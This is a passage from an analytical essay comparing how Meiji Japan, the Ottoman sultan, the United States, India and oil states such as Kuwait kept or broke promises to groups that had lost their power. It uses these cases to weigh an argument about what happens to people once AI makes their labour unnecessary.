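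The reformers' own background probably helped the samurai. Many ministers had been samurai, and their relatives and former colleagues depended on stipends. Some officials also seem to have worried about the poor. Sakeda and Akita describe Abei Iwane, a samurai who tried to give up his stipend in 1874 because he thought it wrong to live on unearned income. The governor of Fukushima kept obstructing him, probably out of concern for samurai who might not manage without their stipends.

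But sympathy did not always protect the old soldiers. Even before 1869, the government had cut the stipends of samurai from defeated domains to little more than subsistence. *National Unification and Land Reform* records that in September 1868, in one group of 5,779 retainers, those with 500 koku lost 70% and those with 5,000 lost 90%. These men belonged to the same class as the reformers but had little power left to defend their incomes. Victorious domains reduced stipends too, so defeat was not the only reason for cuts. Ministers from Satsuma sent an army against Saigō, who came from the same domain. In the Ottoman Empire, Hüseyin attacked the janissaries despite his years among them.

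Conscription made the samurai dispensable as warriors, but the government still needed them as officials and teachers. They could read, keep accounts and run local offices, and former samurai opened hundreds of schools. Some of the government's generosity may therefore have been meant to keep useful people on its side, so it does not show how the government would have treated samurai who had nothing to offer.

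Mahmud did not let concern for his reputation restrain him, though he might have benefited if he had. In 1829, with a Russian army approaching, he called on Istanbul's residents to join a relief force, and they ignored him. He told the city's Muslims to arm themselves, then made the artisans and shopkeepers disarm, possibly because he remembered their ties to the janissaries. High taxes and fear of the Russians would have discouraged people anyway, so one cannot tell how much his treatment of the janissaries contributed to the poor response. He also relied on a reputation for cruelty, and hanged some of the soldiers convicted in the October plot in front of their regiments.

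### What the timing of the bond exchange suggests

Japan's government had wanted to stop paying stipends for years. It introduced conscription in 1873, but it made the exchange of stipends voluntary at first and compulsory only in 1876, after strengthening the army. This suggests that fear of revolt helped keep the stipends in place. The government also had other reasons for delay, since several leading ministers were abroad from 1871 to 1873 and the new state had much else to organize. But fear explains why the government prepared its troops before announcing the compulsory exchange.

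The bonds are weak evidence of goodwill because the government issued them in 1876, when the samurai could still fight, as they soon did. Even if the government expected to win, it might have paid to keep the revolts small. A purely self-interested ruler would also offer compensation before a dangerous reform if it cost less than a larger war.

The years after 1877 are a better test because the rebels had lost and former samurai never again mounted a serious military challenge. The government could have cancelled the bonds without much fear of another revolt, but it finished repaying the 7% bonds in 1891, the 6% bonds in 1893 and the 5% bonds in 1906.

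By then many other people had a stake in the bonds. A law of 1876 let new national banks use them as capital, and the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. By 1879 samurai and former lords had supplied 76% of the banks' capital. The banks held about 27% of all the samurai bonds by value, so a default would have ruined many banks while the government was trying to build an industrial economy. This fits Hanson's argument that a ruler will respect powerless people's property if people he needs rely on the same rules. Goodwill or a belief that states should pay their debts may also have played a part, and the record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

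A claim was not safe just because people other than the soldiers could own it. Civilians in Istanbul had also bought janissary pay tickets, and Mahmud stopped paying them anyway. He did not need their investments, while Japan's government needed its banks. Former supporters who expected a buyout would therefore be safer with bonds held by institutions the ruler depended on than with a pension in their own names.

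### The new soldiers

Neither government stopped depending on soldiers. In 1828 Mahmud kept his best-trained units in Istanbul while his armies were losing on the Danube, probably in part because he feared an uprising. In Japan, artillerymen of the Imperial Guard mutinied in August 1878, partly over their pay and their rewards for fighting in the Satsuma Rebellion. Each government had replaced its old soldiers with new ones who were cheaper and easier to control but could still turn on it.

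Both governments also needed men to fight the old soldiers, and those men could have refused. Mahmud's victory depended on artillerymen who might have changed sides, as they had in 1808. A ruler whose machines could put down a revolt would not have to win such men over first. Because the old soldiers could no longer threaten him, he might see less reason to offer them bonds than Japan's government did, and have less need to kill them than Mahmud did.

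## What happened to written guarantees when the other side lost its power

The samurai's bonds outlasted their owners' power partly because Japan's new banks depended on the bonds. Most written guarantees have no buyers like these banks, and their holders may have nothing left to bargain with by the time they need the promise kept. The United States signed treaties with Native American nations that were once strong enough to defeat its army. India's constitution guaranteed incomes to princes who had given up their states, and the US Congress promised pensions to soldiers of the American Civil War. Both countries had elections and courts, so most of these people had more protection than a dictator's supporters could expect.

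### Why the United States bought land

After independence, the United States had little money and hardly any army. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) argues that Native nations then had the stronger bargaining position, because they could fight well and might ally with a European power. In November 1791 a confederation of tribes killed more than 600 American soldiers in one morning in what is now Ohio. By then the federal government had concluded that buying land cost less than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that the country would rather send troops against settlers who trespassed on tribal land than pay for a war those settlers might start.

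Later governments fought more and negotiated less. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) explains this with a model based on economic theories of lawsuits. Two sides claim the same land, and either can drop its claim, negotiate or fight. As in Fearon's account of wars between states, both sides do better to settle than to fight, unless negotiating costs more than fighting.

Suppose settlers and a tribe each value a piece of land at 100, a war would cost each side 20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 30 to each side, so the settlers will pay up to 70 for the land and the tribe will accept anything above 30. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90%, they will pay no more than 30, and the tribe would rather give up the land for nothing than fight. The settlers' greater strength lowers the price of the land, but it doesn't by itself cause a war.

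War becomes likely if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if someone else pays for it. Suppose the tribe still believes it has an even chance, so it wants at least 30. If a federal army fights at taxpayers' expense, war costs the settlers nothing and they will pay only 10. No price suits both sides, so they fight.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the shift from treaties to war to the growth of a permanent army. Before the war with Mexico in the 1840s, settlers who wanted tribal land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on local militias. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which summarizes their figures, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades and became much more frequent after the army expanded in the Civil War. Another cause, according to The American Conservative's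 *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, was that the nomadic peoples of the Plains had less clearly defined land rights than farming tribes in the East, which made negotiation harder.

French Canada offers some support for the point about who bears the burden of war. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) studies the Acadians, French colonists around the Bay of Fundy who lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. The Acadians had almost no government to fight for them, so they would have borne the burden of any war themselves. In Quebec, by contrast, the French king sent about 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks.

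The count of treaties and battles makes the early period look more consensual than it was, because a treaty signed under threat still counts as negotiation. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, add a stage to the model in which settlers can use violence before they make an offer. That violence might include threats, or settling where they would drive away game and spread disease. In their model, settlers use it to reduce the price they pay, even when both sides then avoid a war. In a 1992 thesis, *The elasticity of force*, Wood similarly concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

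### How the terms changed

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, measured how the terms of these agreements changed. He collected nearly 600 documents from 1784 to 1911, including some that Congress rejected, and used software to compare short strings of characters in their texts. He found that the agreements differed mainly in how much land and other resources they took from the tribe. Conciliatory agreements used words such as "peace" and "friendship", while harsh ones used words such as "relinquish" and "reservation".

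The agreements grew harsher over the nineteenth century. In a later summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling identifies the 1820s as the crucial period, when an increasingly powerful United States could demand more from weakening tribes. The end of the War of 1812 had already removed most of the tribes' hope of British help.

Growing demand for land might also explain the change, since more settlers would want more land even if the country's army were no stronger. Carlos and colleagues respond that this demand should have helped the tribes if their rights had been secure, because it made their land more valuable. They also find that tribes were more likely to give up land in a county when settlers moved into neighbouring counties, regardless of how many settlers were already in the county itself.

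Spirling's results describe what the United States demanded in each new agreement. A stronger buyer can demand better terms without breaking any promise, so how the government treated agreements it had already signed is a separate question.

### How the government treated treaties it had signed

The Cherokee relied on treaties and the courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia kept taking the land, with President Andrew Jackson's support. In 1835 federal officials signed a removal treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to agree to it. Three years later the army forced most of the nation to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

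In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. California's senators opposed ratification, partly because the reserved land contained minerals, and the Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret. The tribes lost the land they had offered and the land they had meant to keep. One senator said the whole US army could not have kept miners off the reservations. If he was right, the federal government was too weak to keep its promise, but settlers' votes also made it reluctant to try.

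The Sioux had more power when they obtained their guarantee. The Treaty of Fort Laramie in 1868 followed a war in which they and their allies forced the army to abandon its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. The treaty reserved the Black Hills for them and required the signatures of three-quarters of their adult men for any further sale. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. Congress later threatened to cut off the Sioux's food, and federal negotiators then collected signatures from only about a tenth of the men. Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus a century's interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

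While Congress broke its promises to the tribes, it strengthened settlers' property rights. From 1830 it repeatedly let people who had settled illegally on public land buy that land at the minimum price, and in 1841 it made this right permanent. This is a problem for Hanson's argument that powerless people are safe when powerful people rely on the same law. Settlers evidently did not think that taking a tribe's land endangered their own farms, and many owned those farms only because a tribe had lost the land.

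Some treaties gave the government permission to change them. One that the Arapaho and Cheyenne signed in February 1861 let the president, with the assent of Congress, modify any provision of their earlier treaties. In 1871, Congress ended treaty-making with tribes. The House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements that only the president and Senate had approved, and it won a one-line addition to a spending bill saying that the United States would no longer recognize any tribe as an independent nation with which it could make treaties.

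When Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties it had already ratified, according to American Indian Magazine's *1871*. Spirling found that the change had little effect on the terms of later agreements, because terms had already been getting harsher for fifty years. It did affect Anderson and McChesney's figures, which could include no new treaties after 1871 even when officials still negotiated. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could override a treaty without the tribe's consent. The Kiowa and Comanche, who lost that case, had been promised the same three-quarters vote as the Sioux.

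The government has kept some cheap promises for much longer. In the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, it promised the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, goods worth $4,500 every year, and it still sends them cloth. The same treaty guaranteed the Seneca, one of the six, that the United States would never claim their land. In the 1960s the government built a dam that flooded about 10,000 acres of that land and displaced some 600 people. The Seneca had sued to stop the dam, but the courts held that Congress could break the treaty.

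### *McGirt* and its limits

In 2020 the Supreme Court enforced part of a promise that the United States had made to the Creek, or Muscogee, in the 1830s. Treaties had guaranteed them new land in the West after they left Georgia and Alabama. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and prosecuted crimes there for over a century as if the reservation no longer existed. One of its courts convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sex crimes committed on Creek land. The Supreme Court accepted his argument that only the federal government could try him for crimes committed there.

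The court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress had never abolished the reservation, and that "we hold the government to its word." The ruling covers a large part of eastern Oklahoma, including most of Tulsa, and Oklahoma's courts soon extended it to other reservations. It greatly increased the work of tribal courts. KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026) reports an elevenfold rise in the Choctaw courts' caseload.

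The decision restrained a state government but left Congress free to abolish the reservation at any time. It took nothing directly from landowners, because it concerned who could prosecute crimes and did not return any land. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Chief Justice John Roberts warned in his dissent that Oklahoma would struggle to prosecute serious crimes, but the decision still required far less of the state than giving up the land.

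The Creek also had more power in 2020 than in 1900. Their citizens could vote, and the nation ran businesses and could afford good lawyers. These advantages helped them bring their arguments before judges who could overrule a state, though they could not force the Supreme Court to rule in their favour.

Later decisions have narrowed what the tribes gained. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had been in the majority, died two months after the ruling, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* that states can also prosecute non-Natives for crimes against Natives on reservations. In 2025, Oklahoma's Supreme Court let the state tax the income of a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation.

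In October 2026 the Pawnee Nation lost a challenge to a decision that lets Oklahoma enforce pollution rules on tribal lands without consulting the tribes, according to KTOK's *Judges Uphold Trump Rollback Of Tribal Consultation Rules* (2026). The judges split two to one (Wild, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*, 2026). Other pending disputes include one about the status of the Osage reservation and another about the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*, 2026).

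### India's princes

When British rule in India ended in August 1947, more than 550 princes governed about two-fifths of the country. Most agreed to join India and soon handed over their states' governments, armies and revenues. In return, the new government promised them yearly payments, known as privy purses, and personal privileges such as their titles. Article 291 of the 1950 constitution guaranteed the payments and exempted them from income tax. Article 362 required legislatures and governments to have due regard to the princes' privileges.

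The princes had some power when they made the deal. A few wanted independence, and Hyderabad had its own army. But Indian troops conquered Hyderabad within a week in September 1948, and by 1950 no prince could have fought the government. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated with them, told the assembly drafting the constitution that failing to honour the guarantees would be a breach of faith. He died in December 1950.

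The princes then received their money for about two decades. The payments ranged from 192 rupees a year for one minor ruler to 2.6 million for the Maharaja of Mysore. By 1970 about 280 families together received about 48 million rupees a year, less than 0.5 per cent of the central government's revenue.

The government kept paying the princes in the 1950s for reasons other than the difficulty of amending the constitution. Amending these articles took two-thirds of the members voting in each house of parliament, and the ruling Congress party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house in each of the first three elections. Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister until 1964, thought the payments too generous but only asked the princes to accept voluntary cuts. He may have felt bound by the promise because he had led the government that made it. He also had practical reasons to leave the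 princes alone, since the payments were small and many former subjects still respected their old rulers, some of whom stood for Congress in elections.

By 1967 some princes had become dangerous opponents of the Congress party. That year Vijaya Raje Scindia, the widow of the Maharaja of Gwalior, helped bring down the Congress government of Madhya Pradesh, one of India's largest states. Other princes campaigned for a party that opposed Congress's economic policies. In June 1967, shortly after an election in which it had lost many seats, Congress called for an end to the princes' payments and privileges. Nehru's daughter Indira Gandhi, now prime minister, also wanted to show voters that she was serious about reducing inequality.

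Her government's first attempt to abolish the payments failed by a fraction of a vote. In September 1970 the lower house passed the amendment by 332 votes to 154. The upper house voted 149 to 75 in favor, but the required two-thirds of the 224 votes was 149⅓. The president then issued orders withdrawing recognition from every prince, which would have ended the payments without an amendment.

Article 363 barred judges from hearing disputes over the agreements the princes had signed, so eight of the princes' claims might have seemed hopeless. But on 15 December 1970, in *Madhav Rao Scindia v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court struck down the orders by nine votes to two. The majority held that the payments were now a duty under the constitution itself, and that the president's power to recognize individual rulers did not let him abolish them all.

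The government obeyed the ruling and called an early election. Congress won 352 of 518 seats in March 1971, and in December parliament passed the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which removed both guarantees and cancelled every claim to the payments. In the official statement of the amendment's purpose, the government objected to privileges "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes," meaning that the princes no longer did anything for the state in return. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 1993.

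The court therefore delayed the breach by about a year. It could protect the princes only while the government lacked a two-thirds majority. The princes might have done better with a buyout in the early 1950s, paid in cash they could invest or government bonds they could sell.

### Pensions for Civil War soldiers

The United States started paying pensions to disabled Union soldiers, and to the widows and children of the dead, while it still needed recruits for the Civil War. A law of July 1862 gave a totally disabled private $8 a month. The last person to receive a pension from that war, Irene Triplett, died on 31 May 2020. She was born in 1930 to an 83-year-old father who had deserted the Confederate army and joined the Union side. Because she had a mental disability, she was entitled to $73.13 a month as his dependent child.

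Courts did little to protect these payments. In *United States v. Teller* (1883), the Supreme Court said that pensions were "bounties of the government" that Congress could withdraw whenever it liked. So a Union veteran had a weaker legal claim than an Indian prince or a Native nation with a treaty.

Veterans had votes instead. Their main organization, the Grand Army of the Republic, had more than 400,000 members at its peak in 1890, and Republicans and Democrats were competing closely for several northern states. President Grover Cleveland vetoed a more generous pension law in 1887 and lost the next year's election, though tariffs were a bigger issue. In 1890 Congress extended pensions to veterans whose disabilities were unrelated to the war. The number of pensioners rose from about 540,000 to 970,000 in three years, and by 1893 pensions took about 41% of federal revenue. The sociologist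 Theda Skocpol calculated that in 1910 more than a quarter of American men aged 65 or over received these pensions.

The government had promised much less in 1862, so this growth went beyond keeping its promise. Congress added to the pensions because veterans voted, but that does not show it would have cancelled the original pensions if veterans had been unable to vote.

Black veterans' experience suggests how such guarantees worked for people with less political power. The law entitled them to the same pensions as white veterans, but southern states had taken the vote from most of their Black citizens by the early 1900s. In a sample of pension files, the historian Donald Shaffer found that about 92% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants succeeded. Lack of votes may be one reason for the gap, but many former slaves also had no record of their birth or marriage, and some officials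 distrusted Black witnesses. Still, most Black applicants received a pension.

The Great Depression tested the promise when few Union veterans were left. In March 1933 Congress cut the pensions of veterans of the Civil War and earlier wars by 10% for one year. It treated the much more numerous veterans of the Spanish-American War and the First World War more harshly, repealing the laws behind many of their benefits and letting President Franklin Roosevelt write new rules. The younger veterans lobbied against the cuts, and a year later Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto to restore much of what they had lost. The oldest veterans kept most of their pensions although they had fewer votes, probably because paying them cost little.

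After the last Union veteran died in 1956, only widows and children remained, and they could not have punished Congress for stopping the payments. But millions of living veterans received benefits from the same agency, and they might have worried about their own if it had abandoned a disabled soldier's daughter. The army also still needed recruits, who could take the treatment of old soldiers' families as a sign of how it would treat theirs. A sense of obligation may also have mattered, and even a weak one could have been enough, since Triplett's pension came to $877.56 a year.

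### Which of these people were truly powerless

Within each case, the holders' power and the cost of paying them changed over time:

| Guarantee | Who could still impose a cost for breach | How long it held | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal land | Tribes' fighters, until about the 1820s in the East and the 1870s on the Plains; later, courts in some cases | Nine years for the Black Hills; longer for some other land | Giving up land that settlers wanted |
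| Goods for the Six Nations | Hardly anyone after the War of 1812 | Since 1794 | $4,500 a year |
| Princes' payments | Courts, and opponents in parliament when they held more than a third of the votes | About two decades | About 48 million rupees a year in 1970 |
| Veterans' pensions | Veterans and their families, through elections | Until the last veteran died in 1956 | About 41% of federal revenue in 1893 |
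| Pensions for the last dependants | Nobody directly, though other veterans had an interest | Until 2020 | $877.56 a year for the last recipient |

The goods for the Six Nations and the pensions of the last dependants are the clearest examples of promises kept to powerless people. The payments to the princes in the 1950s come close. The government had the votes to stop paying and the princes had no soldiers, but the princes still had money and local influence. *McGirt* is a weaker example because the Creek had regained some power and the court enforced only part of what they had been promised. The veterans of the 1890s do not belong in this group because politicians were competing for their votes.

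Governments kept promises to powerless people only when doing so required little sacrifice. They broke any promise that stood in the way of something valuable, such as the gold in the Black Hills or the site of a dam. The princes lost their payments even though the payments still cost the government little, because some princes had made an enemy of the party in power.

Even the cheap promises had more than goodwill behind them. The officials who paid them answered to legislators and courts, and stopping a payment usually meant passing a law in public, which was hardly worth doing to save a few thousand dollars. By contrast, a ruler who controlled his own treasury could stop a pension with a single order.

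## What happened where oil freed rulers from needing their subjects' taxes

Oil has given several rulers a treasury that they control and their subjects hardly pay into. Producing the oil takes few workers, a state company sells it abroad, and the money goes straight to the government. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income a rentier state. These states are the main evidence of how governments behave when they stop depending on their people for revenue, and Drago and Laine rely heavily on them in their argument about AI.

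Oil money could weaken people's influence over their government in several ways. The government can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in how it spends the money. It can hand out jobs and contracts, which keep potential critics content and leave few businesses or associations independent of the state. It can also buy more weapons and pay more police. Growth in factories and offices usually creates educated workers who can bargain with those in power, but growth from oil may not.

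### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested these ideas on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the country's oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, the country's earlier score and other differences. Countries that relied more on oil tended to become less democratic. For a country as dependent as Kuwait, whose fuel exports were worth 46% of its economy in 1995, the estimated loss was 1.5 points.

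Taxes seemed to explain part of this. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and the estimated effect of oil fell by 17% once Ross controlled for these taxes. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, doubted that taxes had this effect in the region, since heavy taxes there had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

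Oil countries might also be undemocratic for reasons that have nothing to do with oil, such as their colonial history. One way to deal with this is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross mentioned in a footnote that when he did so, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, built their study around this kind of comparison, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to keep countries authoritarian.

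Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied with the same data. They pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918 and only four did as late as 1949, so data from most of those two centuries could show little about oil's effects. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers. This later effect remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

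Their explanation fits the theory well, because oil should free a ruler from his subjects only once he receives the money. But many of the richest oil states are close neighbours in the Gulf, which makes it hard to separate the effect of oil from the region's history. Waldner and Smith (2021), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that oil influenced which places on the Arabian Peninsula became countries. Small sheikhdoms with oil survived and appear in the data as durable dictatorships, while larger neighbours absorbed others. When Waldner and Smith correct for this, the apparent effect of oil on authoritarian survival disappears.

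Researchers still disagree, though most lean towards Ross's view on dictatorships. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis that combined 29 studies and found oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. He considers the evidence strong that oil makes dictatorships last longer, but mixed on whether it harms existing democracies. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, think the effects probably depend on who owns the oil, how good a country's institutions are and what its rulers believe.

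These studies measure how democratic a country is or how long its regime lasts, but a dictatorship can last because it pays people well or because it frightens them. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Because of oil, both rulers had equally little need for taxes, so something else must explain why Oman's ruler spent so much more on his people.

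### Kuwait's merchants

Kuwait shows in more detail what happened to people who had once financed a ruler. Before oil, the Al Sabah family ruled a small port whose merchants owned the pearling and trading ships. The merchants paid customs duties, lent the rulers money and employed much of the population. They could also leave. When Sheikh Mubarak raised their taxes around 1910, several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain, and he had to back down to get them to return.

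In 1938 the merchants set up an elected assembly, which took control of much of the administration. But the ruler had begun to receive payments from a foreign oil company. When the assembly tried to take control of these too, he dissolved it, about six months after it first met.

Oil exports began in 1946, and the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. According to the political scientist Jill Crystal, the merchants then gave up their claim to a formal say in government in return for a large share of the new wealth. The state bought their land at very high prices and gave them contracts and import licences, and the ruling family mostly stayed out of their businesses. The merchants' earlier leverage had made the arrangement something like a power-sharing bargain, and oil turned it into a spoils transfer. They became far richer, but they could no longer make the ruler back down by sailing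 to Bahrain.

The ruler could have paid them nothing, but they were still a small, well-organized group that had already challenged him once, and they knew how to import what the growing country needed. Buying their goodwill cost him little compared with his income.

### Parliament and citizenship

Kuwaitis regained a formal share of power after British protection ended in 1961. Manara Magazine (2022) describes how Arab nationalism had spread in Kuwait, where many teachers and engineers were Egyptian or Palestinian. Within days of independence, Iraq claimed Kuwait. The emir, Abdullah al-Salim, called elections for an assembly to draft a constitution, which he approved in November 1962. The constitution created a parliament with 50 elected members who could reject laws and vote individual ministers out of office. The emir could dissolve parliament, but then had to hold elections within two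 months.

Later emirs set this rule aside three times:

| Parliament suspended | Circumstances | Length | What happened to citizens' benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Members attack ministers, and the government fears that Lebanon's civil war will cause unrest in Kuwait | Until elections in 1981 | They continue, and the state starts saving a tenth of its revenue for future generations |
| 1986 | Oil prices collapse, Iran and Iraq are at war nearby, and members investigate ministers | Until elections in 1992 | They continue, and the government supports many Kuwaitis in exile during the Iraqi occupation |
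| 2024 | Repeated deadlock between members and the government | Up to four years, according to the emir's decree | They continue for most citizens, but many people lose their citizenship |

In 1976 and 1986, the emirs broke the political part of the bargain but kept the material part, much as Xi did with China's retired leaders. Parliament could not have enforced the payments while it was closed, so the emirs must have had some other reason to continue them.

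Events since 2024 have exposed a weakness in the material part too. A Kuwaiti's public job, housing and other benefits depend largely on citizenship, so the government can save money by revoking some people's citizenship without breaking its promises to the rest. Agence France-Presse counted more than 37,000 people who lost their citizenship between August 2024 and May 2025, at least 26,000 of them women. The total was roughly one in forty of Kuwait's 1.5 million citizens, and more withdrawals followed. The government accused many of those affected of fraud or of holding a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. Kuwaiti courts generally cannot review decisions about nationality.

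Many of the women had become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis. They lost their political rights, but officials said they would keep their social benefits. If the government keeps this promise, it will have treated them as the emirs treated the whole country in 1976. But the women now hold their benefits as a favour and have even fewer ways to object if the government changes its mind.

### Why the state kept paying

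Oil supplies about nine tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue. In the simple repeated game, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 who could raise that much without his subjects would pay them at most 9% of revenue. But Kuwait spends about four fifths of its budget on wages and subsidies. Some of those wages pay for work the state needs, but government offices also employ many more citizens than they have work for. Fear of losing tax revenue cannot explain this spending.

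Fear of unrest is a better explanation. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's Ben Ali, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (then about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries.

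But fear of unrest did not make the emirs keep parliament open. In the winter of 1989–90, large crowds demanded its return. Police broke up some of the gatherings, and the emir offered only a weaker council. Perhaps he thought cutting salaries would anger nearly every household, while many people would put up with a closed parliament as long as the state paid them.

Foreign threats seem to have done more to make Kuwait's rulers share power. The political scientist Michael Herb attributes the 1962 constitution largely to Iraq's claim to Kuwait, which gave the emir a reason to win his subjects' support. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and in October the exiled ruling family met leading Kuwaitis in the Saudi city of Jeddah. The family promised to restore the constitution, and the opposition backed its return to power. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out, the emir could have broken the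 deal, but he held elections in October 1992. The United States was pressing him to hold them, and Kuwaitis who had organized resistance during the occupation expected them. Foreign threats explain less about the rulers' payments to citizens, since Qatar has also paid its citizens generously without suffering an invasion like Kuwait's.

Family ties probably helped some Kuwaitis more than others. The country had only about 160,000 citizens in 1961, and the old merchant families had lived beside the Al Sabah for two centuries. A ruler may find it hard to abandon people he has known all his life. About 100,000 stateless residents, known as Bidoon, have received much less, although many of their families have lived in Kuwait for generations. Yet from the 1960s the government gave citizenship and benefits to many Bedouin tribesmen with few ties to the old families, because it expected them to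 support the ruling family in parliament against merchants and nationalists.

Low cost alone does not explain much about why some oil-rich rulers provided for their subjects. Kuwait's payments are expensive, even if the ruling family has plenty left for itself. Equatorial Guinea could have afforded clinics as easily as Oman, but its president chose not to build them. Great wealth makes generosity easier for a ruler who already has some reason to be generous, and Kuwait's emirs had several such reasons.

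### Norway's voters

Norway already had democratic institutions when drilling crews found a large oilfield in its waters in 1969. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, points to its stable democracy since 1905, honest civil service, working courts and active press. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl adds that Norway was wealthy enough to have no great need for new revenue. Its governments saved much of the oil money in a fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person. In 2001 its politicians adopted a guideline that limits spending from the fund to its expected earnings. Parliament could drop this guideline at any time, but voters could then punish the parties responsible.

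Other evidence supports the idea that existing institutions matter. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries that had gained oil wealth with combinations of similar countries that had not. Most became less democratic in the long run than their comparison groups, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not.

Since 1997, Brazil has divided royalties from offshore oil among municipalities using a legal formula based on their location and population and the world oil price. Mayors can't control any of these, which makes it easier to separate the effect of oil money from other influences. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) uses this formula to study about 950 municipalities. Where local institutions were weak, mayors with more oil money hired more people,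 spent more on their campaigns and won re-election more often. Even these mayors shared some of the money with the public, because they still needed votes.

Leaders' convictions may also matter. Timor-Leste was poor and had recently emerged from conflict when it came to depend on oil, but it avoided authoritarian rule. Schmoll and Swenson partly credit its leaders' ideology and choices. This somewhat supports the view that values can restrain rulers, although those leaders also had rivals and foreign partners to consider.

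Norway is weaker evidence than it may seem about what happens to people their government no longer needs, because its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norwegians can also vote a government out, which Kuwaitis could not do even when their parliament was open. Norway's example suggests that citizens can keep control of a government that gains a large new source of money, but not that they could do so if the government also stopped needing their taxes, work and military service.

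### What oil does not replace

Oil frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers and police. Ross found in 2001 that oil states spent more on their armed forces, but did not find a difference in the share of their workers who served in them. The shah of Iran had spent much of his country's oil money on weapons, but he still depended on a fairly small number of oil workers for revenue and on soldiers willing to fight for him. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy collapsed.

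The Gulf states come closer in one respect to the future that Drago and Laine fear, because they have replaced much of their citizens' labour as well as their taxes. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait's private sector and make up about two thirds of the population. Kuwaiti citizens have kept high incomes for decades even though the state has needed neither their taxes nor most of their work. This counts against the idea that a government will neglect people as soon as they stop being productive. But citizens still filled the ministries and most senior posts in the army and police, and they could protest together.

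The foreigners have been much more useful to the economy but much less secure. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before the Iraqi invasion. Many fled during the occupation, and afterwards the government pushed out most of those who remained because the Palestine Liberation Organization had sided with Iraq. The Palestinians included many of the teachers and engineers who had helped build the state, but Kuwait could recruit replacements from abroad, and they had no vote or armed force to protect them.

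Kuwait's stateless soldiers, known as Bidoon, were in a position more like the one that automation might create. Before 1990, Bidoon made up most of the lower ranks of the army and police. After the Gulf War, the government dismissed most of them and accused many of collaborating with Iraq, although others had fought or died resisting it. Suspicion was probably part of the reason. But Kuwait had also signed a defence agreement with the United States in 1991 and now relied on American forces for protection against Iraq. The Bidoon could neither vote nor threaten the ruler, and once he had another protector, their years of service did not secure their jobs or bring most of them citizenship.

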